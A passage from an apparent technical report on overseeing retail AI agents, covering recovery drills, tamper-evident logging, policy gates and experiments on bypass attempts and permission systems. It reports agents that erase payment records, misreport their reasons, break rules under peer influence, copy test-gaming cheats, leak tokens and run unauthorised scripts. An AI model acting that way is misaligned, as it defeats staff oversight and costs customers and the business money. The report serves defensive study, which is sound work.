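The last decision is how long recovery may take. Suppose the limit is two hours, loading a snapshot takes 40 minutes, the log replays at ten times its original speed and the final checks take 30 minutes. With one snapshot a day, staff may have to replay 24 hours of changes, which takes 144 minutes and brings the whole recovery to 214 minutes. With a snapshot every six hours, the replay takes at most 36 minutes and the whole recovery at most 106 minutes, which is within the limit.

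The drill itself could run like this, on a full copy of the systems with a simulated payment service:

1. A tester plants a bad change and lets the agents work on top of it for an hour, without telling the staff who will recover the data.
2. When the alarm goes off, staff stop the agents and cancel their credentials.
3. They use the dependency record to decide between repair and a full restore. The tester should set up at least one drill that requires a full restore.
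4. After the recovery, they compare the data with the simulated payment service and correct the differences.
5. They run the same rule checks as in the conflict tests, and then restart one kind of agent at a time.

The retailer passes if it meets both limits, all the rules hold, the restarted agents pay nobody twice, and no used approval or cancelled credential works again. A readable backup file is not enough. Someone who didn't write the recovery instructions should carry them out, since their author may be away when the retailer needs them.

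## Logs that the agents cannot alter

Staff can trace and repair a bad change only if the agents haven't tampered with the records. Nothing stopped the retailer's reconciliation agent from deleting a payment from the shop's own history. A log is independent of an agent if it meets three conditions:

- **The agent does not write the record.** Another program, such as the policy gate, writes an entry whenever the agent tries to act.
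- **The agent cannot change the store that holds the record.** Neither its own credentials nor those of the machine it runs on allow it to edit or delete entries.
- **The agent does not control who reads the record.** It can't switch off alerts or choose which entries staff see.

Staff can easily give an agent control over what they see of the log without meaning to. If the agent summarises the log every morning and nobody opens the log itself, staff see only what the agent included.

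*Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) applies a similar separation to the whole agent. Staff can freely edit the agent's instructions and tone in one part of the system, while the agent acts on company systems from another part, under strict controls and with full records. Xi developed this on a pilot platform for financial institutions, and the platform was not yet in production.

### Four accounts of one refund

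If the refund agent reports, "Refunded £60 on order 4471 after checking with the manager," its report may help explain why it acted, but it doesn't prove that the money went out or that anyone asked the manager. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write the records because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

The policy gate records what the agent requested and whether the gate allowed it, but not actions that bypassed the gate. The operating system records which programs ran and which connections they opened. Those records could show that an agent contacted the payment service directly, though probably not how much it paid. The payment service records the amount but not why the agent paid it.

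OpenAI recommends combining such records so that staff can tell a blocked attempt from a completed action. If the gate refused a £900 refund, staff need to investigate the agent. If the refund went out, they also need to recover the money.

### What an entry should contain

A useful record of the refund could look like this:

| Field | Value | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| User | Dana | Token service |
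| Agent | refund-agent-7 | Token service |
| Task | Complaint 88 | Harness |
| Policy version | Refund policy 14 | Policy gate |
| Requested action | Refund £60 on order 4471 | Policy gate |
| Decision | Allowed | Policy gate |
| Approver | approval-agent-2, with the hash of the text it approved | Policy gate |
| Actual effect | £60 paid, payment 9031 | Payment service |
| Time | Requested 10:02:14, paid 10:02:16 | Each program's clock |
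| Linking identifier | Case 5520 | Harness |

The gate should log the request and its decision before the payment, and the payment service should log the effect in a second entry afterwards. If the system crashes in between, staff can see from the unfinished record what to check. Because the rules change, an investigator needs the policy version to know which limit applied that day. The linking identifier connects the refund to the intake agent's summary and the approval agent's decision.

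Agents' existing logs often lack some of these fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed such logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs never included timestamps and rarely included approvals, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. The study also shows why software should fill in the fields. A simple check relied on text stating where information came from, and one planted line defeated it in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it solved the problem.

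### Hash chains

In a hash chain, a program computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three refunds, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund £60, order 4471 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Refund £900, order 4480 | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | Refund £25, order 4492 | b402 | 19fd |

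If someone changes £900 to £90, the hash of entry 2 changes to, say, 5d77, which no longer matches the "b402" in entry 3. However, a forger who controls the whole file can recompute entry 3 and everything after it. The new chain is consistent, but its last hash is no longer 19fd. The retailer can detect the forgery if it has saved 19fd somewhere the forger can't reach. It can also use the saved hash to detect that someone has cut off the last entry, which leaves a valid chain of two.

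Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), add secret keys to protect a log on a machine that an attacker might later take over. For the retailer, the scheme would work like this:

1. The policy gate and a trusted log server start with the same secret key.
2. The gate uses the key to compute a code for each entry. Nobody can produce the right code without the key.
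3. After each entry, the gate replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key.
4. The log server knows the first key, so it can compute all the later ones and check every code.

An attacker who takes over the gate after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101 and can't compute the earlier keys from it. The attacker can delete earlier entries but can't forge replacements, so the log server will detect the deletion when the gate next contacts it.

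Schneier and Kelsey say this method can't protect entries written after the takeover, because the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. Preventing deletion, they say, requires something like a printer or a write-once disk, because cryptography can't do it. They also note that a machine with a fast, reliable connection can instead send each entry to the trusted server immediately. That is the retailer's best option for its gate, while the keys would be more useful for an agent on a laptop that is often offline.

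### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Sending entries to another server protects them from the agents, but not from an administrator of that server. Shah and Kathrotia exclude this threat from their design. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses it by assuming that the log server is completely untrustworthy and requiring it to prove to outside auditors that it is behaving correctly.

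A hash chain makes such proofs long, because an auditor may need to go through millions of entries. Crosby and Wallach use a Merkle tree instead, which combines hashes in pairs. With four entries, the server hashes each one, combines the hashes of entries 1 and 2, and does the same for 3 and 4. It then combines the two results into a single hash, called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the server supplies that entry, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of 1 and 2. The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the root the server gave earlier.

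Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a log with 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3 KB proof, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

The server can also prove that a newer root covers everything an older one did. Suppose the retailer's log server sends its root to an outside accounting firm at noon, and an administrator deletes the £900 refund from the log an hour later. The server then can't produce a valid proof that connects the noon root to the next one, so the accountants can detect the change without holding a copy of the log.

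A dishonest server might still show one version of the log to the accountants and another to the bank. Auditors therefore need to compare the roots they receive, and at least one auditor has to be honest. According to *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014), Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs websites' security certificates, uses these trees.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest a simpler form of witness, in which machines record the latest hash of each other's logs. If the payment service stores the gate's latest hash every minute, anyone who wants to rewrite the gate's history undetected also has to alter the payment service's log.

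### Missing and false entries

These methods can prove that an entry hasn't changed since a witness received the hash that covers it, but not that the entry was true or that the log contains every event. If the refund agent issues vouchers without going through the gate, the log has no entry for them, and its chain is still valid. If the gate records "manager agreed" because the agent claimed so, the chain preserves a false statement. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious program could send garbage to the log.

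Entries can also disappear before they enter the chain, for example when several processes write at once. Shah and Kathrotia say their design does not stop an attacker from steering an agent onto an unlogged channel or flooding the harness with events. Rate limits help against flooding, but the retailer can find unlogged channels only from evidence outside the log.

### Comparing the log with the payments

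Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same activity to find actions missing from either. For example, a program could compare the gate's log with the payment service's own record every night.

| Gate's log | Payment service | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| £60 allowed | £60 paid | A normal refund |
| £60 allowed | Nothing | The payment failed or is still waiting |
| Nothing | £900 paid | Someone bypassed the gate, or the log lost an entry |
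| £60 allowed | £600 paid | The amount changed after the gate's decision |
| £60 refused | £60 paid | The payment service did not enforce the refusal |

The program should match individual payments, because errors can cancel out in totals. If a logged £60 refund fails and another £60 goes out without a log entry, the totals still agree. The program should also have read-only access to both records, so that it can't erase a mismatch as the reconciliation agent did.

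The comparison works only if the two records are produced separately. If the retailer fills in its payment history from the gate's log, the two will always agree. Matching records don't show that a refund was justified, since the customer may have lied. Neither record shows when an agent reads a customer's address. To find such reads, the retailer would have to compare the database's access records with the tool calls in the harness's log.

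### Clocks and gaps

Clocks on different machines rarely agree exactly. Suppose the gate records an approval at 10:02:15 and the payment service records the payment at 10:02:14. The payment seems to have come before the approval, but the gate's clock may be fast. If each clock can be wrong by up to two seconds, timestamps less than four seconds apart aren't enough on their own to establish which event came first.

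The retailer should synchronise its clocks, but hashes give better evidence of the order of events. If the payment entry contains the hash of the approval entry, the approval must have come first. The nightly comparison also has to allow for refunds that the gate approves just before midnight and the payment service pays just after.

Each program can number the entries it sends so that the log server can detect lost ones. If the server receives 41, 42 and 44, entry 43 is missing. But if the gate stops logging, no later number arrives to show the gap. The gate can therefore send a short "still running" entry every minute, and the server can alert someone after three minutes without an entry.

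The retailer also has to decide what happens to refunds while the log server is down. Stopping them all keeps the record complete, but it means that a fault in the log interrupts business. As a compromise, the retailer could hold refunds of £20 or more and let smaller ones continue for ten minutes, with the gate storing the log entries until the connection returns. Schneier and Kelsey leave a similar choice open when a machine starts a new log, but suggest that in high-security uses the machine may have to wait for the trusted server's confirmation before it records anything else.

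### Privacy and retention

A complete log would contain customers' letters, addresses and bank details, which would make it an attractive target for attackers. A customer's data would also be hard to delete later, because the log is designed to prevent deletion. OpenAI advises companies to keep the references and decisions needed to review an action, and to minimise or redact sensitive content.

The retailer could put only a hash of each letter in the log and keep the letter in a restricted store. Staff can then delete the letter without breaking the chain. An ordinary hash gives little protection to something as guessable as a phone number, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for short identifiers. An attacker can't test guesses against a keyed hash without the key.

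Schneier and Kelsey's scheme also encrypts each entry with its own key, and the trusted server controls who gets which keys. The retailer's fraud team could then read payment entries without seeing complaints, and check that nobody had altered the log.

However, logging less content leaves investigators with less evidence. If hidden instructions in a letter misled the refund agent, they need the letter's text, which can't be recovered from its hash. The retailer might keep letters for as long as customers usually take to dispute a refund, and keep the decisions longer. Crosby and Wallach's tree can support this policy because it lets the server delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed no others.

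### Reading the log in time

Even a perfect log doesn't limit losses if nobody looks at it. If a faulty agent can issue 20 refunds at once and then 10 a minute, at £50 each, it can empty a £50,000 account in 98 minutes. A member of staff who reads the log the next morning will be too late to stop the refunds. Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering also can't be detected in a log that nobody examines. OpenAI dealt with both log tampering and late detection in July 2026.

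Nobody can read 10,000 refund records a week as they arrive, so programs have to check most of them. The retailer could set alerts for a payment without a gate entry, two payments under one approval, and a missing entry number. Each alert should go to a named person who can stop the agents. Staff could test the alerts by making an unlogged payment in a copy of the system and timing the response.

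Programs can also use the log to check an agent's claims before it acts. Xi describes a system called PoEM, which keeps a chained record of the safety steps an agent has actually carried out. The agent may skip a step only if that step is already in the record, so a forged memory of completing it doesn't help an attacker.

Finding the cause of a failure is harder than detecting it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of three early methods on logs of failures in groups of agents. The best method identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. Staff may therefore know from alerts when to stop the agents well before anyone can explain what went wrong.

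### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Only for certain biometric systems does the article list what the logs must contain at a minimum: when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't require hash chains, a separate store or outside witnesses, so a company could probably comply with a log that is not independent in the sense used here.

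The requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly after that, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

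The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses in Annex III. An agent that only handles refunds probably isn't high-risk, but one that assesses customers' credit before letting them pay in instalments might be.

Even for systems that Article 12 covers, how much the logs should contain is debatable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, an ordinary log may show that an employee approved a decision, but not whether the employee looked at the evidence.

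## Experiments on approval gates outside the model

Jing ran an experiment to find out how many dangerous actions an approval gate would stop in a design with four roles. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". An executor checks the approval again before running anything, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate is a program with 17 fixed rules and no language model, so the experiment doesn't test one agent's approval of another's actions.

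Jing wrote 313 test cases and froze them before testing any version of the system.

| Group | Cases | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 54 | Whether legitimate tasks still go through |
| Openly dangerous actions | 74 | Whether the system stops obvious harm |
| Bypass attempts | 122 | Whether it stops dangerous actions in disguise |
| Misused approvals | 31 | Whether an agent can change approved content, or forge or reuse an approval |
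| Faults | 32 | Whether the system refuses to act when, for example, the policy file is missing |

Five of the bypass attempts were malformed and could never have run, so the main results rest on the other 117.

An "ask" normally sends the action to a person, who can refuse it. But in the main results, Jing counted every "ask" as if the action had gone ahead, cautiously assuming that the agent might approve its own request. Fewer attacks would succeed if a careful person answered.

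### What each layer stopped

Jing tested eight versions of the system, and the main comparison uses five of them.

| Version | Bypass attempts let through | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| A gate that matches the text of commands | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 0 of 54 |
| The full architecture with all four roles | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| The same, plus a check of file contents before execution | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
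| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The text-matching gate stopped 64 attempts, the full architecture stopped another 15, and the sandbox stopped another 27, three-quarters of those that had got past everything else. The sandbox result is the easiest to interpret because the last two versions differed only in the sandbox.

The fall from 51 to 36 is harder to explain. Besides dividing the roles, the full architecture accepts structured requests, keeps a complete log and handles failures differently, and any of these could have helped. No two versions differ only in how they divide the roles. Even if the division accounted for the whole fall, it would have stopped 15 attempts, compared with 27 for the sandbox. The text-matching gate already separates the agent that proposes an action from the program that decides on it, but a retailer could get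 that separation by putting a single program in front of its payment service.

The order of the layers also affects the numbers. Jing added the sandbox last, so its count in the table includes only attempts that the gate had missed. The sandbox would probably also have stopped some of the 64 attempts that the gate stopped.

The sandbox also caused all six wrong refusals. Jing traces them to a mismatch between the gate, which allowed work in a temporary folder, and the sandbox, which let the agent write only in its working folder. The retailer would have the same problem if its policy gate allowed refunds up to £100 but its payment service rejected any above £80. Because the experiment included only 54 normal tasks, the true rate of wrong refusals could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

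### The simulated sandbox and the real one

The 7.7% comes from a simulation that predicted how the sandbox would respond to each action. The simulation at first blocked 11 of the 54 normal tasks, but Jing found that five of those 11 only read data, which the real sandbox allows.

Jing then ran 94 of the bypass attempts in the real sandbox, on a copy of the system. Five of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect, or 7.6%. The simulation's rate was similar, but it was wrong about which attempts would succeed. It had also picked out five of the 94, and none of them was among the five that took effect. Three of the real successes deleted files inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work, and leftover files from the agent made the result of a fourth unclear. The fifth showed a gap in the real sandbox by deleting a decoy file outside the folder without any warning.

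There is better evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing compared 88 attempts with the real sandbox on and off. With it off, 45 attempts that it had refused went through, and none that it had allowed were refused.

### Prompts alone

Jing also tested three models without a gate, using only a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged the same 150 cases, drawn from all five groups, five times. Of the 2,250 calls, 2,164 gave a readable decision. The table uses the majority decision for each case.

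| Model | Bypass attempts let through | Normal tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 |

These attack rates probably make the models look worse than they are, because an "ask" again counts as going ahead. A model that asked for approval before every bypass attempt would have followed the prompt perfectly and still had a 100% attack rate. The same caution applies to the 78.1% of openly dangerous operations that the three models let through.

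But the models didn't ask every time. GPT-6 Astra asked in 32.7% of its calls and went ahead in the rest. Even if it went ahead on every normal task and every fault case, it must also have gone ahead without asking in more than half of its calls on the three groups of attacks. So the prompt often failed, but the gap between 89.8% and the gate's 7.7% applies to a system in which only the agent answers the requests. If a person answered them, the gap could be much smaller.

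The same way of counting hides a drawback of relying on prompts, because the table treats normal tasks as carried out even when the model asked for confirmation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash requested confirmation in 62.7% of its calls on normal tasks, compared with 28.0% for Claude Opus 5. If staff had to answer these requests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would interrupt them for most of its legitimate work.

Each model's five answers to a case also often disagreed, even at the setting meant to make output most repeatable. They agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. The retailer therefore can't conclude much from a prompt that passes a test once. A gate with fixed rules always gives the same answer for the same action and rules.

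### Two faults in the approvals

The early version let an agent change content after approval, and two of the seven attacks that did this deleted a decoy file. After Jing made the system check the exact file before running it, none of the seven ran. Across all 31 cases of misused approvals, the check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. It made no difference to the 117 bypass attempts, because they don't depend on changing approved content. If the retailer tested the check only against bypass attempts, it would wrongly conclude that the check was useless.

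The version that could accept used approvals blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse one, and making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. The fault was easy to overlook because a reused approval looked ordinary in the records, and it was found only when a test resubmitted a used approval.

Another fault made the system look safer than it was. A programming error caused two kinds of request to fail every time, and the system recorded each failure as a refusal. A test that counts only blocked attacks would give the system a better score because of this error, so the retailer should also check that its gate allows every kind of valid refund.

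Tying an approval to the exact content approved, even perfectly, can't correct a bad decision. *KedgeFlow* (2026) describes twelve tests of such approvals. In one, the researchers deliberately made the policy too permissive, and a harmful action received a valid approval and went ahead.

### Log records lost to simultaneous writing

The full architecture recorded every stage of every action when Jing ran the main tests one action at a time, but it lost records when several programs wrote to the log at once.

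| Simultaneous writers | Records lost before the repair | Records lost after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0 |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0 |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0 |

Twelve lines were also damaged, and the program that read the log skipped them without warning. To fix this, Jing made each writer lock the file, write its record in a single operation and wait until the disk had stored it. The system then lost nothing in five repetitions at each level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A separate check now counts damaged lines.

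If a shop with 10,000 refunds a week lost 9.66% of the gate's entries, its nightly comparison would flag about 140 legitimate refunds as payments without an entry, and staff could easily miss a real bypass among them. The shop would probably lose fewer entries, because its agents would rarely all write at the same moment, but it should test its log with as many simultaneous writers as it has agents.

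The log also became slower to search as it grew. With 50,000 lines, the system needed 164 milliseconds to find a newly issued approval, because it started reading at the oldest entry. Starting at the newest entry cut this to under a millisecond. If each refund produces four entries, the retailer's log would reach 50,000 lines in about nine days.

### One author, one machine, one benchmark

Jing worked alone and has published the study only as a preprint. All the tests ran on one Windows 11 computer, so the results may differ on other operating systems, especially for the sandbox.

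Jing also built the system and the benchmark. Freezing the cases in advance prevents changes that would suit the system, but Jing fixed faults that the benchmark had exposed and reports the main results for the fourth version on the same cases. New attacks may well succeed more often. The bypass attempts also belong to only 15 families, so many of them are similar.

The study excludes collusion between agents, and nobody tried to persuade a human approver to grant wider access. Jing tested requests for wider access only with nobody there to answer, and the system refused the one request the agent made.

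### Three other permission systems

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for an agent's tool calls but does not enforce them. Before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted, the model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls that the task needs, such as sending messages only to Alice. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the list. A separate program uses formal logic to check whether a change would permit anything new. If it would, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect at once.

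Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the system approved every new permission automatically to imitate a careless user. When the rules stayed unchanged after the first draft, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded.

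Human review reduced the AgentDojo figure to 0%, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who knows about security and rejects malicious addresses, which a tired employee might not do. The workload looks manageable, because only 6% of the proposed changes would have permitted anything new.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that users and agents can't change. Every agent, tool and database has labels for attributes such as trustworthiness or sensitivity. SEAgent tracks how information flows between them and blocks forbidden paths. One rule stops unchecked outside text from triggering changes through a moderately or highly sensitive tool.

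With SEAgent, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, whereas 39.14% succeeded against an unprotected agent. No attack succeeded on an extended version of InjecAgent either, another benchmark of hidden instructions. On ordinary tasks, Ji and colleagues found two false alarms, both in tasks that used at least three tools, and these were 5.13% of such tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which the labels marked as unchecked.

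These results depend on correct labels, which a model drafted and people verified by hand. The rules also have to suit the business. The retailer couldn't use the rule about outside text as it stands, because every refund starts with a customer's complaint. It would have to send those refunds to a person or find a safe way to check the complaints first.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to data instead of tools. A user might let an agent read the calendar for June, and the same limit applies whether the agent uses a programming interface or a web page. On web pages, the system hides whatever the agent isn't allowed to see. Sharma and Grossman tested this on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking, and triggered the forbidden requests by hand. AC4A blocked them, including a request for July and an attempt to read a credit card without permission. These demonstrations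 show that the mechanism works as designed, but they report no rates for attacks or wrong refusals.

AC4A also lacks two features the retailer needs. Its permissions last until someone removes them, so permission to change one calendar event could later let the agent delete another on the same day. Jing's single-use approvals avoid this. AC4A has no direct way to express a limit such as "payments under $200", though Sharma and Grossman plan to add one.

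In all of these experiments that give attack rates, fixed checks outside the model stopped most of the attacks tested. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to talk an agent into forbidden actions. They succeeded 74.6% of the time when the model was the main defence. With an enforced policy, none of 879 attempts at the hardest level succeeded. All these results come from researchers testing their own systems.

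The experiments also suggest that the remaining failures often come from the permissions themselves. Many of the attacks that got past Progent on Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. A gate can also block valid work because it can't determine a tool's effects in advance. In one test in *LEANGUARD* (2026), 13% of the blocked calls used tools of this kind, such as general system commands.

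### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The rates of 0%, 1.0% and 7.7% do not show that SEAgent is the safest system and Jing's the weakest, because the tests start at different points. Jing's cases begin with a dangerous action that the agent has already proposed, so nearly all succeed without a gate. AgentDojo begins with an instruction hidden in data, which the model may ignore. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6.8% of attacks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without any extra defence. A low final rate may therefore be due in large part to the model.

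Researchers who use the same benchmark don't always run the same tests. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks meant to steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel, because they considered them outside Progent's purpose. *AgentCap* (2026) restores both in its own comparison, so that Progent and the newer system are tested against the same 949 attacks.

The experiments also differ in what they count as a successful attack. AgentDojo's scoring can count an attempt as successful even if the gate blocked it, so Shi and colleagues corrected the results of one attack task by hand. In *NOMOS* (2026), the benchmark scored 10.5% of attacks on the messaging tasks as successful with one model, although no malicious action had gone through. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) deliberately counts attempts, even though its test system blocks any real transfer of data.

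The studies also score repeated runs differently. Suppose a model lets a dangerous action through 30% of the time, independently in each run. Scoring a single run would give a failure rate of 30%. *aiAuthZ* (2026) counts a failure if at least one of five runs goes wrong, which would give 83%. Jing's majority rule requires at least three of the five to go wrong, which would give 16%.

The drawbacks are just as hard to compare. Jing's 11.1% is a share of 54 file and command tasks, while SEAgent's 5.13% represents two tasks in a different benchmark. Shi and colleagues measured how often the agent finished its task, which also depends on the agent's ability.

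Most of these rates also leave out mistakes that agents make without an attacker. *LEANGUARD* includes them in tests of customer-service agents, where 338 of the calls that broke the rules changed something without the customer's confirmation. For the retailer, such mistakes may be more common than attacks.

### Tests with groups of agents

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on a group made up of a coordinator and six specialist agents for jobs such as banking and email. Without Progent, slightly fewer attacks succeeded than against a single agent, possibly because dividing the work among specialists kept planted instructions from spreading. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. However, one policy covered the whole group, and all the agents worked for the same user, so the test didn't show what happens when agents with different permissions approve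 each other's actions.

Ji and colleagues gave one example closer to this situation. An untrusted web-browsing agent secretly told a smart-lock agent to open a door, which the lock agent was allowed to do. SEAgent blocked the action because the request had started with an untrusted agent. In a larger test with groups of five and nine agents, Ji and colleagues left out the labels and rules and measured only task success, speed and cost, so that test can't show how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation between agents.

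## Experiments with several interacting agents

Some experiments let agents read each other's messages or build on each other's work, which is closer to the retailer's situation than Progent's group test. Most of the experiments below concern separation of duties or conflicting changes. None of them compares groups with and without separate identities, rate limits or independent logs, and their recovery rates come from agents working alone.

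### Teammates who change their minds

The security company Check Point tested whether teammates can lead an agent to break a rule. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* is a first-hand account by Laurmaa, one of the company's engineers. An agent on a finance team had to write a report using a file from a folder it had been instructed not to open. To follow this instruction, it had to report that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a shared board with updates from ten teammates.

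Only the tested agent ran on a model, which Laurmaa doesn't name. The researchers wrote all the teammates' messages themselves, so they could repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. They also tuned the scenario so that the agent would open the folder in roughly half the runs. Two series of runs had different baseline rates, so each result should be compared with the baseline for its own series.

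| Series | What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and one reversal | Nothing unusual (baseline) | 33% |
| | Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% |
| | Argued that a brief look cost less than three blocked tickets | 9% |
| | Asked for a favour in return for earlier help | 17% |
| | One teammate reversed its position | 48% |
| Several reversals | No teammate reversed (baseline) | 44% |
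| | Four reversed | 74% |
| | Eight reversed | 98% |

Teammates who reversed first agreed with the rule, then wrote in a later update that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like new information, while an agent can more easily recognise an argument as pressure. Another possibility is that the updates showed the agent that opening the folder worked and had no visible consequences.

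The agent broke the rule over 400 times after at least one reversal and never gave a teammate as the reason. In about 90% of these cases it gave no explanation, and in the rest it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. Staff who read only the agent's own account would therefore miss its teammates' influence. To see it, they would need a record of the messages the agent had read, in order.

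The Check Point result suggests a risk for agents that review each other, although Check Point didn't test that arrangement. Suppose three approval agents discuss a large refund on a shared board. Two reject it, then change to "approve", and the third follows. The refund has three approvals, but the third may add almost no independent judgement. The retailer could have each agent submit its verdict before it sees the others, and send the case to a person if an agent later changes its verdict.

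The 98% may not be typical, because it comes from one model in a scenario designed to leave it undecided. A model that starts out firmly against opening the folder might hardly react to its teammates' messages. The article recommends blocking agents' forbidden actions, and Check Point sells software that does this. The scripted teammates may be less of a problem, because messages from agents that had really broken the rule were just as influential in a follow-up test.

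### Rejected work that other agents copy

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with a total of 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

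Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Others worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the difference between single agents and teams came from the instructions. The teams' instructions included a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work. When team agents had an empty record and did not receive the sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated.

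The results also varied by model. With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated normally and 86% did so when the record contained one accepted cheat. For gpt-5.6-terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The experiment that comes closest to testing separation of duties in a group had an AI reviewer read each submission. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the record still showed other agents how to cheat. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated themselves, although the record marked it as rejected in nearly every case. If the reviewer also rejects the copies, little bad code gets through, but each copy is another chance for the reviewer to miss a cheat.

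The retailer could therefore show a rejected refund proposal only to staff and the agent that made it. Correcting a wrong approval later may not stop agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more in some conditions than in others. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

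Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread seems to depend heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

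Direct requests from other agents can also succeed, despite Check Point's result. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes an AE Studio test in which nine coding agents had to repair a pricing service while guarding a secret token. A forum with 24 other agents had the solution, but to join it an agent had to hand over the token and run a setup script. In 181 trials, agents leaked the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary forum, the rates were 2% and 0%. One likely reason the result differs from Check Point's is that the forum with the solution offered something the agents needed, while the teammates in Check Point's test mostly offered arguments.

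OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for much of the leaked material. Of the 43 agents that disclosed the token, only 8 told their users without being asked, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Staff can therefore learn about a leak by questioning an agent, but with a credential proxy the agents would never have held the token.

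### Do different models make different mistakes?

A reviewer that runs on a different model is more useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses public test results to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two related Llama models from Meta did so on 97% of these questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, although no public information connects the two. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong. A more accurate reviewer may therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may match the first model's.

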